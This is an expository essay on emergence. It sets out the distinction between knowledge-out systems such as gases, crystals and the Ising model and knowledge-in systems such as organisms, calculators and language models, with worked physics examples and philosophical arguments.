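# Emergence and engineering in complex systems: the distinction between knowledge-out and knowledge-in systems, and its use for AI

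## Emergence and the idea of a higher-level description

Emergence occurs when a system of many parts develops an organisation that a few higher-level variables can describe and predict without anyone tracking the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a tornado, which depends at every moment on the air and dust that make it up, yet a person can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the nineteenth century. Physicists and biologists adopted the term, and more recently AI researchers have applied it to the abilities of language models, the programs behind chatbots.

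Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, think that the word "emergence" now covers two different things. *Large Language Models and Emergence* separates knowledge-out systems, such as fluids and crystals, from knowledge-in systems, such as organisms and language models. In a knowledge-out system, complex behaviour arises from simple interactions among many simple, similar parts. In a knowledge-in system, it depends on structure that evolution, learning or design has taken in from complex inputs or surroundings. Both categories rely on the idea of a higher-level description.

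### A crystal and a calculator

A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are arranged. Scientists readily call this voltage emergent, but they almost never say the same of a pocket calculator's sums. Yet people can work with either one without knowing about its atoms. A watchmaker needs to know only how the crystal responds to pressure, and a shopkeeper using the calculator needs to know only arithmetic.

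Krakauer and colleagues explain the difference between the calculator and quartz by how each property came about. Engineers designed the calculator to add, so addition is a target property, meaning one at which design, selection or training was directed. No such process was directed at the voltage in quartz. They also point out that every engineered system has to work regardless of microscopic detail, so having an atom-free description cannot be the difference. A calculator would be useless if its answers varied with the positions of individual electrons.

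The philosopher Chalmers (2002) had reached a similar thought in a note he wrote as a graduate student in 1990 and reprinted in *Varieties of Emergence*. He found it odd to call the workings of a program in COBOL, a business programming language, emergent relative to the circuits that run it. The circuits are simple, but all the complexity in the program's behaviour comes from the elaborate structure that programmers gave them, so "you only get out what you put in". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves out artifacts on the ground that they raise issues of their own.

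Whether a system has a higher-level description is a separate question from how it came to have one. The first question can be made quite precise.

### A gas in a box

A sealed box holding four litres of air at room temperature and ordinary pressure contains about N = 10²³ molecules. In classical mechanics, a complete description of the gas lists three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its momentum, a total of 6 × 10²³ constantly changing numbers.

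Coarse-graining replaces these with a few summary variables. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, describes it as a many-to-one map: a rule that takes a detailed state and returns a simpler one, so that many detailed states share the same result. For temperature the rule is little more than an average. If m is the mass of a molecule, ⟨v²⟩ the average of the squared speeds and k a fixed constant (Boltzmann's), then

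kT = ⅓ m⟨v²⟩.

Pressure needs a slightly longer argument. Let a molecule move at speed vₓ towards one wall of a box of length L. It bounces back, hands the wall a momentum of 2mvₓ, and returns after a time 2L/vₓ, so its average push is mvₓ²/L. Now add up the pushes of all N molecules and divide by the area of the wall. No direction in the box is special, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩, and with V for the volume the pressure p obeys

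pV = ⅓ Nm⟨v²⟩ = NkT.

This is the ideal gas law, which holds well when the gas is thin enough that its molecules interact little. It is a small effective theory, meaning a set of rules, stated in coarse-grained variables, that predicts a system's behavior at the level of those variables. Halving the volume at a steady temperature doubles the pressure, and raising the absolute temperature of the sealed box by a tenth raises the pressure by a tenth. These predictions don't require knowing the position of any molecule.

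The summary discards the molecules' positions and velocities. An enormous number of arrangements yield the same temperature, so nobody can work back from the temperature to the arrangement, or use the law to predict where a given molecule will be a second from now. The summary also requires many molecules, and it makes no sense to assign a temperature to just one. Rizi gives the relative fluctuation in temperature as 1/√N, which is about three parts in a trillion for 10²³ molecules and a tenth for a hundred.

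Such a drastic summary can still predict outcomes because of screening off, which the philosopher of science Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, defines by what happens when someone interferes with the system. The lower-level variables and the higher-level variables must each affect the outcome when considered alone. But once the higher-level variables have fixed values, changing the lower-level variables without altering those values must make no difference to the outcome.

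The gas passes this test because its molecules affect the pressure only through their number (N), the volume (V) and the temperature (T). Speeding up all the molecules raises the temperature, and the pressure rises with it. But if two molecules at opposite ends of the box exchange velocities, N, V and T stay the same, and so does the pressure.

Screening off is a matter of degree and depends on the question. Woodward notes that the classical theory of dilute gases explains a good deal but fails for specific heats (the energy needed to warm a gas by one degree), where it needs information from quantum mechanics. The equations of fluid flow have the same form whatever the molecules are doing, but using them still requires a value for the fluid's viscosity.

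Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, argues that the success of higher-level descriptions reflects a feature of the world, not just our limited ability to calculate. Ecology and geology depend on quantum physics, since matter would not be stable if it obeyed classical mechanics. Yet the revolution in physics that began in 1905 left both sciences largely unchanged. On her account, the regularities that ecologists study screen off most of what changed: given those regularities, the underlying physics makes little further difference to ecology. The gas example supports her view, at least for pressure, because even an observer who could track every molecule would find that swapping two velocities left the pressure reading unchanged.

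According to Krakauer and colleagues, any claim of emergence must at least show a coarse-graining that gives a shorter description of the system while still predicting its behavior.

### Anderson's argument

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that one set of fundamental laws governs all ordinary matter, but he rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis that someone who has those laws can start from them and reconstruct the universe. People tend to move from the first claim to the second without noticing. The paper is the best-known reply to the view that, once the laws governing the parts are known, the higher levels are just a matter of working out the consequences.

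His case rests on a series of molecules of increasing size. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The laws of quantum mechanics are symmetric between this pyramid and its mirror image, and the nitrogen passes through to the other side and back at a frequency of about 3 × 10¹⁰ per second. A state of ammonia that does not change in time is therefore an equal mixture of both pyramids. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of the frequency. Nobody had observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, flipping at a measurable rate, although theory implies that it must flip eventually. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms does not flip at all, so a chemist has to treat its left- or right-handedness as a fixed property and disregard the symmetry of the laws.

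In a large crystal the effect is stronger still. Some crystals have a built-in electric polarity, and although the reversed state has exactly the same energy, the crystal would not reverse on its own within the age of the universe. Physicists call this broken symmetry, meaning that a large system usually settles into a state with less symmetry than the laws that govern it. The same laws hold throughout the series, but the useful description changes, and the new description becomes exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

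The history of superconductivity (the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials) supports Anderson's argument. Physicists had every fundamental law needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did. This is good evidence that building upwards from fundamental laws is hard and takes new ideas, but not that it is impossible, since physicists eventually found the explanation. Anderson was also cautious about extending his argument, and allowed that there might be no useful parallel between how complexity appears in many-body physics and how it appears in living things and cultures.

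### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers distinguish between strong and weak emergence. Chalmers defines a fact about a whole as strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from the facts about the parts. Such a fact would mean that physics needs extra fundamental laws, and he believes consciousness is the only clear case. A weakly emergent fact does follow from the facts about the parts, but not in any obvious way.

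Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* makes "not in any obvious way" more precise. A property of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the complete facts about the parts but can be derived only by simulation, that is, by stepping through the interactions one after another. Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, throws out debris in all directions. The only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it, and it settles down after 1103 steps. Bedau insists that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the same steps, so the need for simulation doesn't come from human limitations.

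Oddly, the gas law fails this test, because it was derived in a few lines of algebra, which is the kind of short cut Bedau excludes. He would call the result merely "resultant". The R pentomino passes Bedau's test but doesn't meet the requirement of Krakauer and colleagues for a shorter description that still predicts, because there isn't one for the exact course of its growth. Some systems meet both demands. Bedau reports that in a variant of the game where a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive, random starting patterns all shrink quickly to a few isolated shapes that stay still or blink. Anyone can use this law to predict how a random pattern will end up, though people know it only from watching runs.

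Still, all of these cases are examples of weak emergence in the broad sense, because everything in them follows from the rules that the parts obey. The dispute over crystals, calculators and language models also concerns weak emergence. Both sides can accept that a language model's output follows from its internal numbers and its input. They disagree about whether there is a shorter account of how it works and where its abilities came from.

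### Surprising, sudden, not asked for

In writing about AI the word often means something looser, and Krakauer and colleagues find three such uses in the literature on language models.

"Emergent" sometimes means surprising. Chalmers defines weak emergence by what is "unexpected", and he concluded in his early note that emergence is a psychological property. But surprise varies between observers and fades once the phenomenon is explained. The gas law is no longer surprising, but it still describes 10²³ molecules with three variables.

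"Emergent" can also mean sudden, as when a model's score on a test leaps as developers build larger versions. A leap alone is weak evidence of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues mention a program that does nothing useful until its final control loop is in place, at which point its performance jumps although nothing has emerged. Emergence can also occur without a leap. Temperature, for example, gradually becomes better defined as molecules are added to a box. In *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) treats novelty as the defining feature, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. McKenzie also says nobody has established that discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence.

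The remaining use of "emergent", for abilities that nobody explicitly asked for, is the trickiest because it is close to the reason for calling quartz emergent and a calculator not. Chalmers discusses an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users. The figure 35 appears nowhere in the design, and he is content to call this emergent in a wide sense. But the fact that nobody asked for a property concerns only its origin, not whether the system has any new organisation that a shorter description could capture. It is also unclear what "asked for" means for a language model, because developers need never set it addition as a named task, but the text it learns from contains many sums.

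### How a network is trained

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes on the answer. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. During training, the computer processes an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this a vast number of times. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in huge collections of text. Developers then usually train it further on instructions paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. One well-known model has 175 billion weights. No person chooses any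 of them, but as Krakauer and colleagues stress, the process adjusts every component individually, whereas the silicon atoms in a quartz crystal are all alike.

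## The distinction between knowledge-out and knowledge-in systems

Krakauer and colleagues use "knowledge" broadly to mean structured information, including facts and rules. A knowledge-in system has a mechanism that extracts large amounts of knowledge from a complex environment that already exists. Evolution does this over many generations, a brain does it within one lifetime, and training does it for a language model. Krakauer and colleagues list bodily organs, cognitive capabilities and stock indices as results, so economies are knowledge-in systems too. They classify the many-body systems of physics and chemistry, such as molecules obeying Newton's laws, as knowledge-out. These systems take in no such knowledge, but the structure they produce allows scientists to give knowledge-rich explanations.

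"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" distinguishes knowledge-out from knowledge-in systems because every working machine can be described without its microscopic detail. If that were enough for emergence, calling a language model emergent would tell us little. The paper therefore sets different expectations for the study of each kind of system. Someone studying a knowledge-out system, such as a fluid, tries to show how simple local rules, repeated across a huge number of near-identical parts, produce the large-scale behaviour. Someone studying a knowledge-in system, such as an organism or a trained network, can't use that approach, because the complexity may have been put in piece by piece. According to the paper, people in these fields often say "engineered", "evolved" or "learned" where a physicist would say "emergent".

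### Three criteria in one definition

The two halves of the definition are not opposites, because "knowledge-out" describes the parts of a system and how they interact, while "knowledge-in" describes where the structure came from. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish quartz from a machine partly because the crystal's voltage was never a target. The distinction therefore involves three separate questions: whether the parts are simple and alike, whether the structure came from outside, and whether anyone or anything was aiming at the property.

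For natural quartz, the answers all support the same classification. It consists of silicon and oxygen in a repeating pattern. Heat and pressure, which contain no instructions, are enough to form it. Nothing in nature aimed at the voltage. However, factories also grow quartz for watches because of the voltage, which makes it a target in at least one sense. The atoms in factory-grown quartz are arranged as in a natural crystal, so the answer to the question about targets can differ between crystals with the same structure.

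Like a crystal, a calculator is made of many parts of a few standard types, in this case tiny switches called transistors. It differs from a crystal in its wiring, which engineers designed to follow procedures that people had already worked out. One of these is CORDIC, which computes sines and cosines by repeatedly adding numbers and shifting their digits. The calculator's structure clearly came from outside and was meant to produce correct arithmetic.

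Flocking is harder to classify. Krakauer and colleagues count it as knowledge-in because the habits of each real bird evolved in a complex environment. They refer to a computer model that Craig Reynolds published in 1987, in which each simulated bird avoids crowding its neighbours, steers towards their average heading and moves towards their average position. No rule mentions the flock, yet the flock parts around an obstacle and joins up again. But the simulated birds are simple and identical and follow three short rules, which fits the definition of a knowledge-out system. Asking whether flocking was a target doesn't help much. Reynolds wanted flocks, so flocking was a target in his program. Natural selection may have favoured flocking itself, or only the individual habits that happen to produce it.

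A lookup table stores a ready-made answer to each possible question. A table giving the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. The entries are all alike in form, somebody had to supply every one of them, and correct sums were the target. The table therefore gives the same result as the calculator on all three criteria, although the two work in completely different ways. Changing the table's entry for 412 + 309 from 721 to 700 makes only one answer wrong, but damaging the circuit that carries a digit from one column to the next makes the calculator get a huge number of sums wrong, because they all depend on that circuit. The three criteria don't capture this difference, which matters a great deal for whether there is any organisation inside.

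The source of the structure seems the most reliable of the three, and it is what the names refer to. Whether parts are alike depends on the scale at which one looks, since every machine consists of a few kinds of atoms. Whether a property was a target can depend on somebody's plans for it. McKenzie also gives weight to the source, noting in a footnote to an example about literature emerging from language that the analogy with physical systems is imperfect, because an external agent creates the novel or the poem, whereas physical systems develop their properties spontaneously.

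### Knowledge-in systems can be emergent

A knowledge-in system can still be emergent. Krakauer and colleagues' examples of emergence in evolved and engineered systems include flocks, insect colonies that use resources efficiently because each insect leaves a chemical trace for the others to follow, and a network of artificial neurons that can recover a whole memory from a damaged or partial version. John Hopfield, who described this network in 1982, attributed such abilities to a large number of "simple equivalent components" (quoted in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*). The strengths of the network's connections depend on memories that someone has stored in it from outside, so it is a knowledge-in system, even though Hopfield's description sounds like that of a knowledge-out system.

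Krakauer and colleagues seem to retract part of this when they write that people would hardly call a global property emergent if extensive training "programs" it. Read strictly, this rules out every target property, including the flocks in Reynolds's program. A milder reading, which rules out only properties trained in without a coarse-grained internal model, fits the rest of their argument better. They describe an extreme case in which the inside of a knowledge-in system ends up matching every detail of its surroundings, as in a lookup table, so that no such model forms or is needed. Training might fill in answers one at a time in much the same way, and researchers couldn't tell from the answers alone. Berti and colleagues similarly take the knowledge-in label to raise the standard of evidence, because an impressive ability could result from sophisticated engineering unless researchers can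 find a coarse-graining inside the system.

Systems can be classified by where their structure comes from and whether an effective theory of them exists. The table below gives an example of each of the four combinations. The arrangement is new here and does not come from Krakauer and colleagues.

| Source of the structure | An effective theory exists | No effective theory exists |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions among simple, similar parts | A gas in a box, whose pressure follows from the number of molecules, the volume and the temperature | The exact growth of the R pentomino in the Game of Life, which people can find only by running it |
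| Complex inputs or surroundings | A calculator, whose answers follow from arithmetic whatever the individual electrons do | A telephone directory, which has no summary much shorter than itself that still gives the numbers |

People entered everything the directory contains, and apart from the area codes no rule connects the names with the numbers. The table of sums is harder to classify, because arithmetic predicts its answers as well as it predicts the calculator's, so behaviour alone does not distinguish the two. Krakauer and colleagues would still separate them, because they want to reserve the word "emergence" for language models that combine successful performance with coarse-grained representations inside the network. A list of a million separate sums does not meet that standard.

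The calculator contains general procedures, but the paper describes its functions as "engineered (rather then emergent)" because of how those procedures got there. This is a fact about the calculator's past, and it adds nothing to what anyone could learn by taking the calculator apart. The description may well fit ordinary usage. But using one word for both a system's origin and its internal organisation makes it easy to conclude that a system has no internal organisation because people put its procedures there, and the calculator shows that this doesn't follow.

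### A network that matches by chance

A thought experiment separates the two facts completely. Suppose that a company trains a network with 175 billion weights. Elsewhere, a machine fills a network of the same design with random numbers, and by chance every number matches the corresponding trained weight. If each weight takes up 16 bits and all patterns are equally likely, the odds against this are about 1 followed by 843 billion zeros to one, so it will never happen, but it is logically possible.

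The two networks give the same output for every input. If the trained network has a group of units that tracks, for example, whether a sentence is in the past tense, the lucky one has it too, and switching the group off has the same effect in both. Any effective theory of one is therefore an effective theory of the other. Screening off also holds in both networks or in neither, because Woodward's test for it depends only on what would happen if someone changed the variables, which is the same for both whatever their past.

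Their histories have nothing in common, though. Training produced one network by extracting structure from a large collection of text, whereas the lucky network arose without any such extraction. The lucky network is not a knowledge-out system either, at least as the definition stands, because its weights all differ and its abilities depend on exactly how they differ. It can fit neither half of the definition because the halves are not opposites.

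Krakauer and colleagues appeal to the origin of a system's structure when they write of mechanisms that "extract" knowledge from environments. Someone might object that the lucky network also contains knowledge, since it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", just as the other network does. One could call a system knowledge-in whenever its structure matches the world, however the match came about, but the label would then no longer mark any difference in origin. An ordinary copy of a trained network does have the relevant history, at second hand, because copying passes on structure that training took in earlier.

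A better objection is that the lucky network never went through emergence, which Krakauer and colleagues describe as a reorganisation brought about by adding parts or changing how they connect. This is true of emergence as an event. But once its weights are in place, the lucky network has whatever coarse-graining the trained one has.

People supplied the arithmetic for both the calculator and the table of sums, and both were meant to give correct sums, but only the calculator has a general procedure for adding. Systems with similar histories can therefore be organised differently, and the same organisation could in principle arise from different histories. The distinction between knowledge-in and knowledge-out is mainly about a system's history, while emergence is about its present organisation. A system's history is still useful evidence of what it can do. Someone who knows that a network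 learned from French text has good reason to expect it to handle a new French sentence, whereas someone who knows only that a network's weights are random would have to test it or look inside.

### The surprise test

An older proposal depends on a third factor, the observer. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained that researchers who build lifelike computer programs were calling any unexpected result emergent. They proposed a test with three conditions. First, a designer has built the system by describing local interactions in one language. Second, an observer who knows the design describes the system's overall behaviour in a different language. Third, the link between the local interactions and the overall behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

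They applied the test to four systems. In one, simulated wasps place bricks on a grid, and each wasp looks up what to do in a table of the brick arrangements it might see. The colony builds nests strikingly like real ones, and the system passes. Langton's ant, which moves around a grid of black and white cells, also passes. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves it produces a "highway", a repeating strip that continues indefinitely in one direction. A wall-following robot fails the test. Its designer gave it one behaviour for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles, and anyone who knows this can easily work out that it will follow walls.

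Ronald and colleagues judged that the remaining system, Reynolds's flock, was a clear case of emergence in 1987. They said that it might no longer pass their test, even though the program had not changed, because its wide use in computer graphics had removed the surprise. They accept that the verdict depends on how sophisticated the observer is, and they compare their test to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether a person can tell it from a human in conversation. Such a test may be adequate for deciding what to call a result in one research field, but it is a poor guide to how a system is organised.

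The wasps are the most interesting of the four here because each wasp's behaviour is just a lookup table, yet none of the tables lists the nest. The parts of a system can therefore be pure stored knowledge while the whole has an organisation that nobody stored. Ronald and colleagues make their test less subjective than it first appears by judging how quickly the surprise wears off, or in other words how hard it is to get from the rules to the behaviour. Bedau's requirement of simulation concerns the same difficulty without referring to anyone's surprise.

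The test requires a designer, so it applies only to systems that people have built, and not to quartz or a flock of real starlings. Krakauer and colleagues find built systems the hardest to classify.

### Order from disorder and order from order

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger noticed before Krakauer and colleagues that order seems to have two sources. In *What Is Life?* (Schrödinger, 1944), based on his 1943 Dublin lectures on how living things manage to be so orderly, he points out that the known laws of physics are mostly statistical. A chemist can predict that half the molecules in a flask will have reacted after one minute and three-quarters after two, but not which ones. In his final chapter, *Is Life Based on the Laws of Physics?*, he calls this "order from disorder" because the single molecules behave irregularly and the regularity appears only in the average over a vast number of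 them.

Heredity cannot rely on such averages, and *What Is Life? Revisited* (Nicholson, 2025) reconstructs Schrödinger's reasoning. He used an estimate that a gene is not much larger than a million atoms, which is too few for the averages to be reliable, and a cell holds only one or two copies of it. Yet genes are remarkably stable. The protruding lower jaw of the Habsburg rulers, for example, persisted in the family for centuries. Schrödinger concluded that the hereditary material must be a solid held together by strong chemical bonds, so that existing order produces further order, a second principle he called "order from order".

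Schrödinger also saw that the solid couldn't be an ordinary crystal. A crystal such as quartz repeats one small pattern, and he compared it to wallpaper. A gene has to be "aperiodic", more like a tapestry by Raphael, in which each part of the design is different and has its own function. Only a structure of that sort can hold a plan for a whole organism in so little space. His distinction, drawn nine years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA, is quite close to the one between a crystal of interchangeable atoms and a network of individually adjusted weights.

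Schrödinger's distinction differs from the one between knowledge-out and knowledge-in systems. He also counted clocks and the motion of the planets as order from order, at least at first sight, because astronomers can trace the planets' present positions back to the time of the Pyramids without using statistics. A clock got its structure from a clockmaker, but the planets' orbits were not learned or designed. Order from order requires only that earlier order persists, however it arose. The idea of knowledge-in adds that the order came from the surroundings through evolution, learning or design.

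Schrödinger is talking about food when he writes that an organism keeps "sucking orderliness from its environment", though this can look like the same idea. Organisms avoid death, the state of maximum disorder, by taking in well-ordered matter and energy and returning them in a degraded form. He notes that a lump of coal, together with the oxygen needed to burn it, is also highly ordered in this sense. However much of this order a cell took in, it would not gain the instructions for making an eye.

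Nicholson argues that Schrödinger's picture of the organism as clockwork, with its stress on rigid, specific molecules, encouraged an engineering view of the cell that experiments increasingly contradict. The general contrast between statistical order and order copied from earlier order doesn't depend on that picture.

### Self-organisation and selection in living things

Schrödinger's contrast suggests that physics is on one side and biology on the other. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman disputed the placement of biology. In *The origins of order* (1993), he argues that self-organisation, the spontaneous appearance of order, played an important part in the origin of life and may matter as much as natural selection in life's later evolution. He calls this "order for free", which is also the title of his 1996 work. Krakauer and colleagues similarly remark that emergent structure can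 come "for free".

Kauffman's best-known example concerns cell types. Genes switch one another on and off, and he modelled them as a network in which each gene is either on or off and its state at the next step depends on the genes that control it. Suppose a network has two genes, and each is on at the next step if the other is off now, and off if the other is on. If only one gene is on, it stays on and keeps the other off. If both are on, they both go off, then both come on again, and they keep alternating. The network has four possible states but only three lasting patterns of activity, called attractors. Kauffman proposed that the cell types of an animal, such as muscle and nerve, are the attractors of a much larger network of this kind. He studied networks with random wiring, so selection did not produce the attractors in his models.

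Newman (2021), in *Self-organization in embryonic development*, rejects this explanation. In animal cells, specialised proteins help bring genes with related functions together in insulated regions of the nucleus, and nothing outside living things works this way. Newman concludes that cell types are not a product of general physical or mathematical principles. This is a good objection to the claim that evolution did not have to build cell types, but a weaker objection to describing them as attractors, because a network that evolution has built piece by piece can still settle into a few lasting patterns.

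Krakauer and colleagues treat their pair of terms as equivalent to Newman's earlier pair, "generic" and "genetic". Newman and Comper (1990), in *'Generic' physical mechanisms of morphogenesis and pattern formation*, call a process "generic" if it occurs in both living and non-living matter, as surface tension, adhesion and convection do. They reserve "genetic" for highly evolved molecular machinery. In one of their examples, researchers mix cells from two embryonic tissues, and the cells gather into clusters of their own kind and finally separate, like oil and water. Similarly, pigmented eye tissue from a chick embryo spreads over a ball of heart tissue, much as one liquid drop can engulf another. In tissues and liquids alike, the result depends on how strongly the cells or molecules stick to their own kind and to the other kind. Unlike oil molecules, cells need evolved machinery to move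 about, but their sorting follows the same physics.

The two pairs of terms do not match perfectly. Newman and Comper count reactions between diffusing chemicals as generic, whereas Krakauer and colleagues list Turing patterns, the stripes and spots that such reactions can produce, as knowledge-in. They disagree because they draw the boundary of the system in different places. Newman sets aside what happens inside cells and counts development as self-organised only if physical processes among the cells account for the form. Krakauer and colleagues include the evolution of the parts. The flock of birds was hard to place for the same reason. Researchers can treat the flock as a knowledge-out system if they take the birds and their habits as given, but they are studying a knowledge-in system if they ask how the birds acquired those habits.

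A feature can also move from one category to the other over time. Newman and Comper suggest that many body forms first arose through generic physical effects, and that evolution later added genetic mechanisms that made the useful ones develop more reliably. The original physical conditions may since have disappeared, so an animal could have the same layers or segments as its distant ancestors but form them in a completely different way.

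If that is right, a structure's appearance is poor evidence of its source, and Newman thinks many biologists have overlooked this. Stem cells in a dish can form structures that resemble early embryos, and researchers often describe the process as self-organisation because nobody arranges the cells. But the cells carry the genomes of species that appeared millions of years ago, and Newman would expect them to have evolved ways of rebuilding their usual forms.

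## Knowledge-out systems in physics and chemistry

Embryos have a long evolutionary history, which makes it hard to see what simple parts can do unaided. This is much easier to see in a magnet. Physicists have studied the Ising model, a simplified magnet, for about a hundred years, and McKenzie values it because that work has definitively answered questions that people still argue about for more complicated systems.

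### The Ising model

Imagine a large square grid with an arrow at every site, pointing either up or down. Write s = +1 for an up arrow and s = −1 for a down arrow. The energy of the whole grid is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ.

The first sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring sites, and the second over all sites. J is the strength of the coupling between neighbours. When J is positive, two neighbours that agree lower the energy by J, and two that disagree raise it by J. The external magnetic field is h. When h is zero, the formula is symmetric between up and down.

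To set the arrows moving, researchers add an update rule. The one McKenzie gives, known as Glauber dynamics, takes an arrow, works out the pull on it from its neighbours and the field, adds some random noise, and points the arrow in the direction of the result. If b is J times the sum of the four neighbours, plus h, then in the standard version the arrow points up with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2b/T)),

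where T is the temperature measured in units of energy. At low temperatures an arrow nearly always follows its neighbours. At very high temperatures it points up or down almost at random.

Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity varied from outside. The order parameter, which shows the change in organisation, is the magnetisation m, the average of all the arrows. In the table, J = 1 and h = 0. The middle column gives the chance that an arrow points up when three of its neighbours point up and one points down, and the last column gives the size of the magnetisation in a very large grid.

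| Temperature | Chance that the arrow points up | Magnetisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 98.2% | 0.999 |
| 2.00 | 88.1% | 0.911 |
| 2.20 | 86.0% | 0.785 |
| 2.26 | 85.4% | 0.613 |
| 2.30 | 85.1% | 0 |

Between the last two rows the behaviour of a single arrow hardly changes, yet the magnetisation of the grid disappears. The magnetisations come from an exact formula that grew out of Lars Onsager's 1944 solution of the model:

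m = (1 − 1/sinh⁴(2J/T))^(1/8), where sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2.

This reaches zero when sinh(2J/T) = 1, so the critical temperature is

T_c = 2J / ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.269 J.

Below T_c, most of the arrows point the same way, although the energy formula favours neither direction. This is the kind of broken symmetry Anderson described in crystals, and strictly, it occurs only on an infinite grid. McKenzie reports that before Onsager's solution, many scientists doubted that interactions between neighbours alone could produce order across a whole system. Real magnets have such a transition, which Rizi puts at around 450°C for a fridge magnet.

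Apart from the layout of the grid, the model contains three numbers, J, h and T. Doubling all three leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the ratios J/T and h/T matter. A grid of 100 by 100 arrows has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, and those two ratios determine the probability of every one. If the coupling between each pair of arrows were chosen separately, as in Hopfield's memory network, the same grid would need 49,995,000 couplings.

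Adding a few more numbers to the model produces many different structures. Materials scientists use the model for alloys by letting "up" stand for, say, a silver atom and "down" for a gold one. McKenzie describes a study of one such model, on a lattice of stacked triangular layers, in which researchers found 32 stable arrangements at absolute zero. Six needed only interactions between nearest neighbours, and the others appeared when the researchers added longer-range interactions or interactions among several atoms at once.

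### Why most details drop out

The Ising model leaves out nearly everything physicists know about magnetic atoms, including their quantum mechanics. From about 1920 to 1950, many physicists thought it irrelevant to magnetism. They changed their minds partly because the three-dimensional version fitted measurements on fluids, even though fluids have no arrows. When the model describes a fluid, "up" means that a small cell of space contains a molecule and "down" means that it is empty. The order parameter is then the difference in density between the liquid and its vapour, which vanishes at a critical temperature.

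Just below T_c, the magnetisation of the square grid is proportional to (T_c − T)^(1/8). On a triangular grid, where every arrow has six neighbours, the critical temperature rises to about 3.641 J but the exponent is still 1/8. In three dimensions the exponent is about 0.326, and the density difference in real fluids follows nearly the same exponent. Physicists call this agreement between physically different systems universality. According to McKenzie, such exponents do not depend on the strength of the coupling, the spacing of the sites, or weak interactions beyond nearest neighbours.

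The explanation is a repeated coarse-graining called the renormalisation group. In Rizi's illustration of the basic step, a majority vote replaces each block of four arrows with a single arrow. The new grid has a quarter as many arrows and its own effective couplings, and the step can be repeated on it.

For a chain of arrows, an exact calculation is possible if one removes every second arrow instead of voting. Let K = J/T. Adding up the two possible states of a removed arrow gives a total weight of 2 cosh 2K if its neighbours agree, where cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, and 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling K′ between those neighbours has the same effect if

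e^(2K′) = cosh 2K.

Starting from K = 1, the coupling falls to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. It falls towards zero from any starting value, so a chain has no magnetisation at any temperature above absolute zero.

A square grid does have a critical temperature, T_c. Close to it, arrows influence one another across many sites, so many rounds of coarse-graining are possible before the range of influence shrinks to a single site. Each round roughly doubles the gap between the actual temperature and T_c and weakens the effects of most other details. Suppose one such detail, perhaps a weak diagonal coupling, loses three-quarters of its strength each round. After ten rounds, each arrow stands for a block about a thousand sites wide, and the detail has less than a millionth of its original strength. By then, magnets and fluids that began with different details have nearly the same effective description.

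Some details do affect the large-scale behaviour, including the number of dimensions, as the chain shows, and the network of interactions. McKenzie points out that if the interactions favour opposite states in neighbours, a square grid can still become ordered, but a triangular one cannot at any temperature above zero, because three mutual neighbours cannot all be opposite to one another. Knowledge-out systems are nevertheless simple in a stronger sense than having a short description, because researchers can get many of the details wrong and still correctly predict the large-scale behaviour near the transition.

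### Why squeezing quartz separates charge

In quartz, each silicon atom is bonded to four oxygen atoms, and each oxygen atom to two silicon atoms. Silicon carries some positive charge and oxygen some negative charge. In a simplified flat picture, the crystal consists of six-sided rings in which positive and negative charges alternate.

In an unsqueezed ring with a positive charge at the top, a negative charge at the bottom and a vertical bond on either side, the three positive charges and the three negative charges have the same average position, at the centre of the ring. Suppose the top and bottom are then pushed together by a small distance Δ, and the bonds can tilt but not shorten. The top and bottom charges each move inwards by Δ/2, while the four side charges keep their heights. The average position of the positive charges moves down by Δ/6 and that of the negative charges moves up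 by Δ/6, leaving them Δ/3 apart.

All the rings in the crystal face the same way, so these separations add up and opposite faces of the crystal become oppositely charged. Stretching the crystal reverses the charges. Along the most favourable direction, a force of one newton moves about 2.3 trillionths of a coulomb of charge, enough for electronics to detect.

The arrangement of the atoms explains the effect, without assuming that anyone intended the crystal to produce a voltage. Silica glass contains silicon and oxygen in the same proportions as quartz, but its bonds point in all directions, so squeezing it produces no overall voltage. A perfect quartz crystal has a regular arrangement, and specifying it takes only two lengths for the repeating cell, four numbers for the positions of the atoms within it, and a choice between the left-handed and right-handed versions.

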